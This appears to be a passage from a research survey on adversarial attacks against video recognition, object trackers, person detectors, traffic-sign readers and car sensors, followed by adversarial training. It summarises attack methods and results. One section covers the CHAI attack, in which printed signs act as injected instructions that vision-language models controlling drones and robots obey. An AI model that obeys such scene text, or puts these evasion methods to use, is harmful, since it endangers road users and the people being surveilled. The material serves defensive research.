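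Changing a few frames can also fool models without recurrent memory. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% on I3D after changing one frame. The attack combines added noise with spatial warping and measures the change by SSIM instead of a norm, so these rates are not comparable with those from tests at a fixed ε. For models that use optical flow, *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) reports that iterated attacks needed to change two or three frames on average.

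### Why flicker is easy to see

A change confined to one frame can appear as a flash. Norms don't measure this because they don't depend on the order of the frames. For example, a brightness offset that alternates between +2 and −2 has an average size of 2 but changes by 4 at every frame. An offset that repeats 4, 5, 6, 5 has an average size of 5 but changes by only 1 at every frame. The second offset is larger under any norm, but it looks more like a gradual change in lighting.

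Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added one colour offset to each whole frame and penalised two properties of the sequence:

thickness = (1/3T) · Σ ‖δₜ‖₂²,
roughness = (1/3T) · Σ (‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂² + ‖δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁‖₂²),

where T is the number of frames and δₜ holds the red, green and blue offsets for frame t. The first part of roughness penalises changes between frames, and the second penalises sudden reversals. On one deliberately difficult video of a juggler, minimising thickness gave an average offset of 2.97% of the pixel range. Minimising roughness raised it to 7.45%, but more than halved the average change between frames. Pony and colleagues judged the second version less noticeable.

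For I3D, with 90 frames per clip, the attack has 270 unknowns. Perturbations computed for individual videos fooled the model every time, with an average offset of 1% of the pixel range. A universal perturbation needed much larger offsets:

| Largest offset, share of pixel range | Computed flicker fools I3D | Strongest random flicker fools I3D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (13/255) | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% (26/255) | 58.4% | 23.6% |
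| 15% (38/255) | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51/255) | 93.0% | 48.0% |

At the largest setting, random flicker fooled I3D on nearly half the videos, so the 93% figure partly reflects I3D's vulnerability to any strong flicker. The same applies to transfer, where a sequence computed on one 3D network fooled another, R3D, on 74.6% of videos, but randomly shuffled flicker also fooled R3D on 57.6%.

### Attacking a live stream

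A classifier for live video usually processes overlapping clips, so the same frame appears at different positions in several clips. An attacker may know how long each clip is and how far the window moves, but not where the first clip began. The frame that the attacker treats as the fifth in a clip may be the ninth in the classifier's clip. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, computed perturbations for the same frame in both positions and found an average correlation of only 0.39 between the two.

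Their solution was a sequence of 16 perturbed frames that repeats throughout the stream and works from any starting point. They also wanted to hide one action, such as shoplifting, without disrupting the recognition of others. They trained a generator to produce a sequence p that would

minimise λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + roll(p, o))) + Σ −log Q(x + roll(p, o)),

where Q is the probability of the correct label and roll(p, o) moves the last o frames of p to the front. The first sum covers clips of the action to hide, and the second covers all other clips. Training used every offset o from 0 to 15, which is EOT applied to the clip's position. The largest change to any pixel value was 10/255.

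The table gives the share of target clips that C3D misclassified, averaged over all offsets. Jester is a dataset of 27 hand gestures.

| Action to hide | Trained for one offset | Trained for all offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick, UCF-101 | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Sliding hand right, Jester | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Shaking hand, Jester | 57.8% | 79.0% |

In the first two cases, C3D still recognised 87.5% and 81.0% of clips showing other actions. These rates are about nine points below its normal accuracy on each dataset, so an operator might notice a problem.

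Repeating a single perturbed frame throughout the clip also avoids the alignment problem, because every offset gives the same sequence. This worked about as well for the first two actions, but the success rate for the third, shaking a hand, fell to 70.9%. No other gesture in the dataset closely resembles that motion, so the attack probably has to disrupt the motion as well as the appearance.

Pony and colleagues also shifted their flicker sequence at random during training, so that it no longer had to be synchronised with the video. This lowered the universal attack's success rate on I3D from 93.0% to 83.1%. They then played such sequences through a colour LED bulb in a room with a camera. They made the sequences smoother because the bulb can't change brightness instantly, and set its normal brightness to about half of the maximum so that it could go both up and down. In one example, I3D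 labelled ironing as drawing. The effect was delayed when the attack started and stopped, because the model's clip took 90 frames to fill with new ones. These demonstrations show that the attack can work in a real room, but not how often it works. People could also see the universal pattern.

### Query attacks and help from image models

Estimating a gradient from queries is harder for video because there are so many more values. V-BAD, from Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, uses image classifiers to narrow the search. Each step works as follows:

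1. Perturb every frame using three ImageNet networks and average the results.
2. Divide each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.
3. Query the video model to estimate a weight for each patch. A negative weight reverses the perturbation in that patch.
4. Apply the weights and take one PGD step.

At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, targeted attacks on I3D and a CNN+RNN model succeeded on 93% to 100% of videos and took about 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average. Untargeted attacks always succeeded and took 197 to 3,642 queries on average.

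These results give only limited support for transfer from image models to video models. In a targeted test on 20 UCF-101 classes, using guidance from a single image network instead of random starting patterns reduced the average number of queries from 107,499 to 57,361. But the image perturbations had a cosine similarity with the video model's gradient of only −0.0003 before the patch weights were applied, which is no better than chance, and 0.0047 afterwards. The image networks probably find useful patterns within each patch but often give them the wrong sign, which the queries then correct. Using random groups of pixels instead of square patches required 56% more queries, which supports this explanation.

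Another approach limits the search to the most important frames. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) describes an attack that removes the perturbation from one frame at a time. If the wrong answer still has a high probability, that frame matters little and the attack can leave it clean.

*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) introduces GEO-TRAP, which instead gives the search directions a simple motion. It draws one random noise frame and makes a copy for each frame of the clip, with three numbers setting each copy's shift and size. It then uses two queries to test whether moving along this direction helps. The older Motion-Sampler attack moves the noise according to the original video's optical flow. The table compares the two attacks' success rates and average queries at a perturbation limit of 10/255,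 for two of GEO-TRAP's best results and two of its weakest.

| Attack and target model | Motion-Sampler | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, SlowFast, Jester | 100%, 1,906 | 100%, 521 |
| Untargeted, TPN, UCF-101 | 75.8%, 20,369 | 76.1%, 17,716 |
| Targeted, C3D, Jester | 98.2%, 26,704 | 100%, 6,198 |
| Targeted, TPN, UCF-101 | 31.6%, 151,409 | 40.0%, 141,629 |

GEO-TRAP's advantage depends on the model and dataset. Its average query counts include failed attacks, while V-BAD's do not, so the two papers' counts are not comparable.

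### Misleading a tracker

A self-driving car has to follow objects over time as well as detect them. Most trackers predict where each known object will be in the next frame and match the prediction to the detector's boxes. They allow for detection errors by waiting before they drop or create a track. The recommended settings in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), at 30 frames per second, keep a track for 60 frames without a matching detection and start a new one only after six frames of consistent detections.

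An attack on the detector alone therefore has to hide a car for 60 frames in a row to erase it from the tracker's output. Jia and colleagues conclude that this needs a success rate of over 98.3% per frame. Even that may be too low, because if frames were independent, an attack with this success rate would hide the car in all 60 only about 36% of the time.

One attack targets a tracker's estimate of a car's motion. In the first attacked frame, a patch on the car removes the car's true box from the detector's output and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. In later frames, the patch only has to hide the true box while the track drifts away.

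A simplified example shows why this usually takes more than one frame. Suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the image, and the false box is 30 pixels to the right. If the tracker accepts half of this shift, the track moves 15 pixels and gains a speed of 15 pixels per frame. The tracker scores a match by dividing the overlap of the two boxes by their combined area, and it needs a score of at least 0.3. When the true box returns after one attacked frame, the predicted box is 30 pixels away from it and the score is 70/130, or 0.54, so the tracker recovers. After three attacked frames, the predicted box is 60 pixels away and the score is 40/160, or 0.25, so the tracker treats the car as a new object.

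The false track can last another two seconds, while the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. A parked car could seem to pull out into the road, or a car ahead could briefly disappear. In tests on 20 driving clips, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, while attacking the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. Deleting tracks sooner would remove false tracks faster, but it would also make it easier to erase an object by attacking only the detector.

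Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand and perturbed recorded frames digitally, so the results don't show how a real car would respond to a printed patch. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports that attacking pedestrian trackers directly works better than attacking object detection.

### Defences that use time

Because video unfolds over time, a defender has extra information to check. Li, Song and colleagues suggested looking for sudden changes in the predicted action between frames or clips. They also suggested checking that the action fits the objects in view, since a football makes kicking more plausible than applying make-up. They left both ideas for future work and did not test them, so there is no evidence that either would withstand an adaptive attack.

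Both have weaknesses. A single frame often can't show whether a hand is moving left or right, so predictions for individual frames may disagree even on clean video. An attacker could also add the consistency check to the attack's loss and aim for one plausible wrong action throughout the stream. A fair test would include this attack and target the object recogniser as well.

Choosing clip boundaries at random is unlikely to defend against attacks on live streams, which already allow for it. On UCF-101, training the attack for every offset restored almost all the success it had lost through misalignment.

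### Video-language models

Recent work has moved from attacking models that label actions to attacking models that answer questions about a video in text. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains a generator of adversarial videos to disrupt the text these models produce, and evaluates it on MMBench-Video, a benchmark of short and long videos.

An attacker may also want to make a model slow and expensive to run. *VidDoS* (2026) describes a universal patch that makes models generate much longer answers. Video-LLaVA produced an average of 462.55 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 30.65 normally. That is about 15 times as many, although the paper gives the ratio as 17.9. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B reached the 512-token limit on the BDDX and VideoSimpleQA datasets, so its answers might have been longer with a higher limit. Because the attack uses a patch, its success rates are not comparable with those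 of attacks that make small changes across the whole frame.

Some attacks on these models need no perturbation. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) considers an attacker who inserts harmful clips that people can plainly see but the model leaves out of its answer. The attacker sends no queries and doesn't know the model's design. Many video-language models process only a sample of the frames, so they can miss a clip. If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, the samples are 7.5 seconds apart, and a three-second clip at a random position has about a 60% chance of falling between them. No limit on ε covers this attack, so a tester of a content filter also needs to insert visible clips of different lengths at different points in the video.

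## Attacks on cameras and objects in the physical world

An attacker can print a pattern, alter an object or shine a light at the camera lens. The attack needs to keep working as the distance, angle and lighting vary.

### What a physical attack has to survive

A camera captures less detail from a printed pattern that is farther away. If a pattern 300 pixels wide covers only 30 pixels of the camera's image, each camera pixel averages a 10 × 10 block of the pattern. A fine black-and-white checkerboard then turns plain grey, while stripes 50 pixels wide remain visible.

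A flat pattern looks half as wide when seen from 60° to the side, and a pattern on cloth distorts when the cloth folds. Printers and changing light shift the colours. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour balance, and the software may resize the picture. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), detection software may squeeze the image into a square, which distorts a patch and makes it much less effective.

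Researchers build these conditions into the attack's objective. A typical one is

minimise E[L(A(p, x, t))] + α · TV(p) + β · NP(p),

where A(p, x, t) is the scene x with the pattern p placed in it after a random transformation t, such as a change of size, angle or brightness. L is the attacker's loss, for example the detector's confidence that a person is present. The average over transformations is EOT, which also works against randomized defences. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it and used it to make solid objects that fool classifiers from many viewpoints.

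TV, or total variation, is the smoothness term. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A low value favours large areas of similar colour, which survive distance and blur. NP is the printable-colour term. For each pixel, it measures the distance to the nearest colour c that the printer can produce:

NP(p) = Σ min ‖pᵢ,ⱼ − c‖₂, with the minimum taken over the printable colours.

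If a pixel in the pattern is pure green (0, 1, 0) and the closest printable colour is (0.1, 0.65, 0.3), that pixel adds 0.47 to the printability penalty. The weights α and β set how much attack strength to give up for a pattern that survives printing. Averaging makes the pattern robust only to conditions that the attacker simulated.

### From stickers to clothing

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) averaged over images as well as transformations to compute one patch that works in many scenes. They did not try to hide the patch. In their demonstration, a printed sticker on a table made a classifier label the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. They warned that defences against small perturbations might not work against such a large one.

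In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen for 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The other 15.2% of frames matter if a car needs only a few good frames to register a sign.

A classifier is given an image of the sign, but a car has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection within months. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to detectors, so the objection held for the original signs but not for all altered signs.

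Attacks on person detectors followed. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues trained a patch for a person to carry. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the printed patch hid people from the YOLO detector. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues trained patterns against several detectors at once and tested them on posters and clothes.

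Clothing is harder to use than a flat print because it bends with the body. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) filmed people moving. Outdoors, its shirt hid the wearer from the detector 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a shirt printed with Thys and colleagues' patch. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) modelled wrinkles and the curve of the body, and *DAP* (2023) added simulated creases to a more natural-looking patch.

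| Source | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial T-shirt* | About 10 points above the physical rates | 59% on YOLOv2 and 48% on Faster R-CNN, with new people and places |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | 86.56% on YOLOv2 | Up to 100% standing still, 77% moving |
| *DAP* | Up to 82.28% on YOLOv7 | 65% on YOLOv3-tiny |

The gap for *DAP* can't be attributed to printing and cameras alone, because the two tests used different detectors. The digital rate also isn't always higher than the physical one, as the cloak's result on people standing still shows. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests its defence only on digital stickers and treats the result as a lower limit on robustness to physical ones. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it needs checking for each attack.

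A single patch also fails when the wearer turns round. To avoid this, *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covered whole garments with a repeating texture, so that a camera sees a working piece of it from any side. *DePatch* (2024) found that both this texture and Thys and colleagues' patch lost much of their effect under simulated physical changes. Later textures look like ordinary camouflage, including those in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023). *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its camouflage from small tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

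Covering more of the body also defeats defences designed for small patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made one set of clothes that fooled an undefended Faster R-CNN 96.06% of the time in physical tests. The same clothes fooled nine defended versions of the detector more than 64.84% of the time. Certified defences such as *PatchCleanser* (2021) offer proofs of robustness, but only against patches up to a stated size.

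### Altered signs and commercial cars

Most of these tests used research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign readers in four cars sold in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The four came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, the study doesn't identify which four it tested or which result belongs to which car.

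Wang and colleagues tested attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from four cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The team rebuilt three published attacks because none had public code: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They computed each pattern on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove past each printed sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. Every car recognised all the unaltered signs of the types it could read.

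With five combinations of car and sign, three attacks and two substitutes, there were 30 tests:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Tests that succeeded on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE's paper had reported success on an unidentified commercial car, but the attack failed on all four cars tested here. Both successes were on the stop-sign function of the car that reads both kinds of sign, and both worked in all three runs. Those patterns therefore fooled that car's stop-sign reader more easily than they had fooled the research models.

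Three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions about any single combination, since a pattern that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations account for 84 failed runs, so the low overall success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car from all five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

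#### How sign memory changes the result

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues displayed a real sign to each car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. These cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it, whereas the trackers described in the previous section drop an object within a few seconds.

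A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but it would never hide a sign and would always make a false one appear.

To calculate the effect, divide the distance d from which the car can read the sign into n equal segments. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate per frame in segment i, v the car's speed, and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has d/(v·t) chances to memorise it, and the success rates are

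hiding: Π fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t)),
appearing: 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t)).

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, hiding works 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed stop signs measured outdoors against research detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. The hiding attacks had full knowledge of the detector:

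| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates false signs. Measured frame by frame, it seemed about a third as effective as the hiding version, but its success rate rose to 87.6% against systems with sign memory. When transferred to other detectors, the false-sign version succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding version 12.4%. A false stop sign that causes sudden braking may be a more realistic threat to cars with sign memory than a hidden one, but Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

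Sign memory probably explains less of the commercial result than these figures suggest. The one car without sign memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the only car fooled by any pattern had sign memory. Differences between the cars' models and the substitute models could account for much of the attacks' failure, as they do in other transfer attacks. The formula also treats each chance to detect the sign as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one moment is likely to fool it at the next, so the true success rate of hiding a sign may be higher.

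The slow driving speed in the car-park test matters too, because it may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car that can read a sign from 30 m away takes about 13 seconds to reach it at 5 mph and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If memorising takes one second and the attack works 90% of the time at each chance, the formula gives a 24% success rate at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

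### Attacks on the sensors

A car can check its camera against LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, but this helps only if an attacker can't make both sensors agree on the same error. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that exploits the camera's poor ability to measure distance. A box in the camera image corresponds to a widening pyramid of space, and an object anywhere along it could fill the box. False laser returns inside that pyramid match the image but put the object at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three LiDAR-only systems and five models that combine the two sensors in three ways. Other researchers have made solid objects designed to mislead both sensors at once.

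Attackers can also use light to change how a sign appears to a camera without touching the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another, called GhostStripe, relied on many cameras recording an image row by row. Flickering LEDs produced stripes in the camera's image that people couldn't see.

#### Stereo depth

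A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between their images:

distance = f · B / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. Suppose f · B is 120. An object 10 m away then shifts by 12 pixels. If its surface has a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 match just as well, and they correspond to 15 m and 7.5 m. The algorithm has no reliable way to choose between them.

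Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this ambiguity with simple repeating patterns, which let them control the estimated distance without adversarial machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR.

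In a driving test with real equipment, a pattern shown for half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The result at speeds up to 40 km/h came from the CARLA driving simulator. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) says the pattern in the driving test resembled a checkerboard and was projected onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the same error, so manufacturers have a safety reason to fix it even if nobody attacks. Existing defences did not work, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the matching scores to detect and suppress ambiguous depths.

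#### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

High dynamic range (HDR) cameras combine several exposures of different lengths to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. They compared the effect with that of steady light and randomly timed flashes.

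The effect varied greatly between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and 24.9% were that much darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, both figures were about 34%, and the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attacks but in none of the 20 control trials. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

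"Darker" here means darker than a scene lit by the control light. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attacked picture was only slightly darker than the same dim room with no added light. The picture from a camera with HDR off also darkened by at least half in 27% to 30% of frames, so combining exposures isn't the only cause.

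Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the OpenPilot driver-assistance software, in a parked car with the light 3 m directly in front. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, but a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither during the attack. Because the car was parked and the test didn't examine what the software detected or planned, the results don't show a driving failure. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m and stayed below about 8% in daylight.

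### Words that act as instructions

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks robots and drones that send camera images to a vision-language model and act on the text it returns. The attacker displays a sign with words such as "Proceed onward", which the model reads correctly but treats as guidance about what to do. The attacks described earlier instead make a system measure or recognise something wrongly.

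CHAI searches for the sign's wording and look, including its colours, so that one sign works across many images. The attacker needs no access to the weights but is assumed to know the task and the system's written instructions. Burbano and colleagues tested two models that newer ones have since replaced. The table gives the share of images for which the model returned the attacker's chosen answer, and the figure in brackets is the rate without a sign. The first three rows use images not used in the search.

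| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 71.4% (0%) | 52.2% (21.9%) |
| Driving | 81.9% (2.1%) | 51.3% (33.1%) |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 91.0% (0%) | 66.5% (15.0%) |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 87.8% (4.3%) | 54.3% (17.4%) |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside the route | 92.5% (4.3%) | 42.1% (17.4%) |

In a separate landing test in the AirSim simulator, the attack diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The robot-car tests used real printed signs and the robot's own camera, but their success rates are based on the model's answers to photographs taken from the robot, not on collisions.

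In one of these tests, GPT-4o's answer identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model recognised the scene correctly but erred in obeying a stranger's sign. Limiting ε or training on perturbed images doesn't address that error. Better text recognition may make it worse, as Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates on GPT-4o to its superior ability to read text. A defence has to distinguish text the system should obey from text that is only part of the scene, which is difficult for a vehicle that must obey real road signs.

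Appearance still matters, so the distinction is not absolute. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded on 25.5% of images with GPT-4o, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.75%. Poorly chosen words with optimised colours succeeded on only 6.3%. The police-car attack, which put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, is also closer to a disguise than to an instruction, because a person might make the same mistake.

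### Does laboratory success predict harm on the road?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues tested four cars and concluded that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial systems in general. These results are compatible because the 2019 attack made one system misread a sign, whereas the later study tried to hide signs from several systems. Sign memory's protection against misreading depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which nobody has tested on these cars.

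The average success rate over many cars and patterns, 6.67%, is the best available estimate for an attacker who puts up a published pattern and waits for whichever car comes along. But someone who buys the target car can try patterns in private until one works, so the relevant figure for them is the best result on that car, which was 100% for one stop-sign reader. Laboratory transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work, since one of the two successful attacks had a published rate of 18.9%, while the attack with a rate of 89.8% failed on every car tested.

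An attack that reliably causes a perception error may still cause no harm. A driver may notice a stop sign that the camera missed, a map may record the sign, and radar may detect an obstacle that the camera missed. Domeke and colleagues note that radar and LiDAR can't replace the camera for reading lane markings, signs or the colour of traffic lights, so the protection other sensors give depends on the task. The braking test by Bhupathiraju and colleagues comes closest to demonstrating harm, because it followed the error through to the vehicle's response, but it took place at a controlled site under conditions the attackers chose.

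Success in the laboratory is therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, but poor evidence of how often it would cause an accident. Manufacturers can't use the low average to prove safety, nor can researchers convert a per-frame success rate into a crash rate. Either claim requires testing the complete vehicle at normal speeds, with its memory and other sensors working, against an attacker who has had time to practise on the same model.

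## Training a model on adversarial examples

Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed images, either alongside ordinary ones or in place of them. Both of the 2018 defences that survived the tests by Athalye and colleagues used it, and it remains the main way to make the model itself harder to fool. It doesn't rely on hiding gradients or keeping the weights secret, but it takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

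### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over w: E[ max L(x + δ, y; w) ], with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner problem is an attack and the outer one is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for the attack. With these settings, one step of plain adversarial training runs as follows:

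1. Take a batch of 1,024 images and add a random perturbation within ε = 8/255 to each.
2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the current weights. Together they can move a pixel value by 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient.
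5. Discard the perturbations and compute new ones for the next batch.

Adversarial training recomputes the adversarial examples at each step because each update changes which perturbations mislead the model. A network trained on a stored set could learn to resist those examples and remain vulnerable to others. With recomputation, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

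### TRADES and the weight β

TRADES, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), separates accuracy from consistency. For each image, it minimises

L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list departs from the first. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. With β = 0, this is ordinary training.

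Suppose that, in a two-class problem, model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while model B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Model A has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226; model B has 0.357 and 0.022. At β = 1, A has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.38. At β = 5, which Bartoldson and colleagues used, B has the lower total, 0.47 against 1.24. A larger β therefore favours a model whose predictions change less under attack, even if it is less confident on clean images.

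In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared TRADES with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs of each:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |

On the smaller network, TRADES made about 325 more errors per 10,000 clean images and 88 fewer under attack. It does not always trade clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, both its clean and robust accuracy were worse, and on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger network, it gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

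Training details can matter more than the choice between the two losses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and got 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% AutoAttack accuracy. Both figures differ from those of Wang and colleagues by over two percentage points, in opposite directions.

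### Two ways training goes wrong

#### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, test accuracy often keeps improving long after the network fits its training images. The fall in robust test accuracy can't be detected from training loss or clean accuracy alone.

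Under attack, even a leading model can be much less accurate on test images than on its training images. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with APGD on cross-entropy. The network kept 93.44% accuracy on its training images but 73.87% on test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.15% and 93.27%, a gap less than a third as wide.

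The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring PGD accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights from its peak. On the late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard, PGD training with early stopping had 53.42% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' original model and 53.08% for TRADES. The early-stopped network was twice as wide as the other two, which accounts for part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that much of TRADES's apparent nine-point lead over PGD was due to when training stopped.

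Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights,

w̄ ← τ · w̄ + (1 − τ) · w,

and uses w̄ for predictions. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates, which smooths out changes that fit only a few recent batches. Adversarial weight perturbation instead attacks the weights during training. After computing δ, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

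Wang and colleagues list 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 trained with weight averaging, and 81.11% and 50.09% with weight perturbation. Their own run of plain PGD training on the closely related ResNet-18 reached 82.92% and 46.74%. Averaging therefore seems to add about three points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, although the figures come from different experiments.

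#### Catastrophic overfitting

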